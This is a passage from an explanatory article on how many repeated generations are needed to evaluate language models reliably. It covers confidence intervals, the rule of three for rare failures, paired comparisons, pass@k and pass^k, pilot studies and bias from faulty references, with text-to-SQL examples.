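Those rows could be well off, because the company's set has 25 questions and the next has 38. The pattern is still plausible, because runs differ more when a task involves more steps and choices. Conversations add more variation. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) had models carry out database tasks in a dialogue with a simulated user. On a soccer database, GPT-4o succeeded on 62.8% of tasks in a single trial but on only 30.2% in all three. Such a steep drop is possible only if success on many tasks was uncertain, and it implies that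 repeating the tasks could narrow an interval by about 58% or more.

### The success rate of one question

Sometimes a single question matters, such as the one behind a company's monthly revenue report. Averaging over other questions is then no help. If the model passes a share $\hat{p}$ of $k$ generations, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{k}}.$$

The interval is widest at a success rate of 50%:

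| Generations | Margin at worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

Seven passes out of ten therefore say little. A Wilson interval, which works better with small numbers, runs from 40% to 89%.

A single generation is even less informative. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's success rate on a math question from the grade of one response, then used that estimate to predict pass@k. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error rose from 0.05 at $k=1$ to 0.15 at $k=64$. A small predictor trained to use the model's internal activations was more accurate, with an error of only 0.01 at $k=64$.

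Many questions need far fewer than 100 generations. At a success rate of 95%, about 20 give a margin of 10 points, although the simple interval is less reliable when the rate is this close to 100%. Anavi and colleagues trained a program to determine when to stop, based on the number of runs so far, the share that agree and how much that share has moved recently. A question counts as settled if the share would stay within five points over the next 30 runs. In their tests, the program used 35% fewer runs than a standard statistical stopping rule. About a fifth of the questions had settled within ten runs.

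### Ruling out rare failures

A model that passes every run may still fail occasionally. If its failure rate is $f$, the probability of no failures in $k$ runs is $(1-f)^k$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

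| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A query generator that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing five runs out of five. Showing with 95% confidence that a report goes wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate after $k$ runs is roughly $4.7/k$, so the same claim needs about 470 runs.

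### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find the same questions hard. If both take the same test, much of the effect of the choice of questions cancels out. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance across questions of the difference between the two success rates. The variance of the gap between the scores is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w_A + w_B}{k}\right).$$

Suppose both models have the same $w$ and $\sigma^2$ as before and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.06, compared with 0.30 if they had answered unrelated questions. These are the standard errors of the gap, in points:

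| Generations per question | Different sets of 500 questions | The same 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 1.30 |
| No limit | 2.45 | 1.10 |

Repeated generations help much more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model. Increasing $k$ can shrink the margin of error by up to 42% for the paired comparison, but only by up to 15% for a single model's score. A three-point gap between two models is within the margin of error with one generation per question (±3.7 points) but exceeds it with five (±2.5 points).

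An evaluator can estimate the standard error of the mean difference between two models without knowing $\tau^2$ in advance. The evaluator subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of the 500 differences by $\sqrt{500}$.

Beskorovainyi generated one answer per model for each question and compared the models with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one. Suppose there are 45 such questions and 30 favor model A. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Such splits will still occur by chance when many comparisons are made, so Beskorovainyi used a stricter threshold to account for his 30 comparisons.

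Even greedy runs need some allowance for noise. If $m$ marks flip at random between two runs on 1,534 questions, the standard deviation of the change in score is about $\sqrt{m}/1534$. The highest flip rate he saw through a commercial service was at least 3.7%, or 57 questions, which gives a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. He therefore advises against interpreting differences below about one point.

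### Pass@k, pass^k and votes

Estimating pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ queries passes, takes at least $k$ generations per question. With exactly $k$, the estimate for each question can only be 0 or 1. For a question with a success rate of 10%, the true pass@8 is 0.57. An estimate from eight generations has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one from 16 generations has a standard deviation of 0.31. Twice $k$ generations per question is a sensible target if the budget allows it.

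Estimating pass@$k$ for large values of $k$ often doesn't justify the extra compute. Moussa and colleagues generated 128 queries per question, or about 196,000 per model on BIRD's development set. The model trained with EliteReplay scored 52.5% at pass@1, 66.2% at pass@8, 71.0% at pass@32 and 74.8% at pass@128. A team that wants to show its users eight candidates could stop at 16 generations per question to estimate pass@8.

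With a few runs per question, an evaluator can also fit a curve to the distribution of success rates and use it to estimate pass@k. Zhou, Wen and colleagues did this with five runs, and their error for pass@3, averaged over many random splits of the problems, was about one point. They didn't test the method at values of $k$ much larger than the number of runs.

Estimating pass^k, the chance that all $k$ queries pass, also takes at least $k$ generations per question, and it can be far lower than the single-attempt score. The best model that Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested in *FinancialAuditBench* passed 69% of individual attempts at auditing tasks, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of tasks. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), text-to-SQL got different marks across three attempts on 7 of 20 questions, even at temperature zero. The paper counts a question as solved only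 if all three attempts pass.

A majority vote over 16 generations yields one mark. Repeating the vote several times per question, with 16 generations each time, shows how stable that mark is.

### Choosing a number

These suggestions assume about 500 questions and variances like those in the example:

| Aim | Generations per question |
|---|---|
| Score on new questions, with more questions available cheaply | 1 |
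| Score on new questions, with costly questions | 5 to 15 |
| Score on exactly these questions, to within one point | 5 |
| One question's success rate, to within 10 points | About 100 |
| One question's failure rate below 10% | 30 without a failure |
| One question's failure rate below 1% | 300 without a failure |
| Gap between two models | 1, then 5 if the gap is close to the margin |
| pass@k or pass^k | At least $k$, preferably $2k$ |
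| Accuracy of a vote of $m$ | Several times $m$ |

Since $w$ differs so much between systems, it is best to measure it in a small pilot first:

1. Generate two queries per question, at the temperature that users will get. A greedy run can't replace them: on MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% over 50 random generations.
2. Count the questions with two passes, one pass and none. Suppose the counts are 320, 60 and 120. The mean success rate is (2 × 320 + 60)/1000 = 0.70. The marks differ on 12% of the questions, so $w$ is 0.06 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.
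3. Put these values into the variance formula and see what a larger $k$ would gain for the claim in question. For a standard error $s$ on the fixed set, the number needed is $k = w/(n s^2)$. With $s = 0.005$, or half a point, this gives 4.8, so five generations are enough.
4. Add a third generation if the decision is close. Otherwise, spend the rest of the budget on more generations or more questions, whichever reduces the error more.

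A pilot gives only a rough estimate of $w/\sigma^2$. Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimated it from two runs on half of their problems and checked the estimate on the other half. The average error was about 0.26, compared with a typical value of 0.34. Using three runs reduced the error to about 0.2.

Disagreements between runs can also help build the final interval. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Its method produced narrower intervals than a uniform baseline for 15 of the 16, by a median of 30.6%. These intervals were for claims about the fixed benchmark.

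### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Every standard error in the tables above measures random variation. Suppose a model's true accuracy on the 500 questions is 75%, but faulty references fail 25 more correct queries than the number of wrong queries they pass. The expected score is then 70%, five points too low. The typical total error combines this bias $b$ with the standard error $s$:

$$\sqrt{s^2 + b^2}.$$

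| Generations per question | Standard error for these 500 | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 5 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 5 | 5.00 |

Generating a hundred times as many queries improves the total by about a tenth of a point, but it also makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. If the same bias affects a claim about new questions, a 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 32% of the time with one generation per question and about 18% of the time with very many, because the extra generations narrow the interval without removing the bias.

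Runs can agree closely even when the test setup has a fault. One of the services that Beskorovainyi used deleted spaces next to digits, so `LIMIT 1` arrived as `LIMIT1` and the query crashed. Two full runs through that service scored within 0.2 points of each other, but both scored about three points lower than the same model did when he hosted it himself on a rented machine. After he restored the missing spaces, the scores were 54.5% and 54.9%.

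The wording of a question also matters. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark question normally has a single hand-written phrasing, although users could ask the same thing in many ways. Because repeated generations from one phrasing do not average over the effect of its wording, five generations can instead be split across five phrasings, which averages over some of that effect.

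Repeated generations can help evaluators find bad references. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Zhang, Cai and Chen picked out the 18 questions on which Llama 3.1 70B usually gave the same answer but almost never matched the reference. A manual check found that eight of them had a wrong reference answer or more than one reasonable reading. Text-to-SQL evaluators can likewise check the questions for which a model's queries usually return the same table but the reference query returns a different one.
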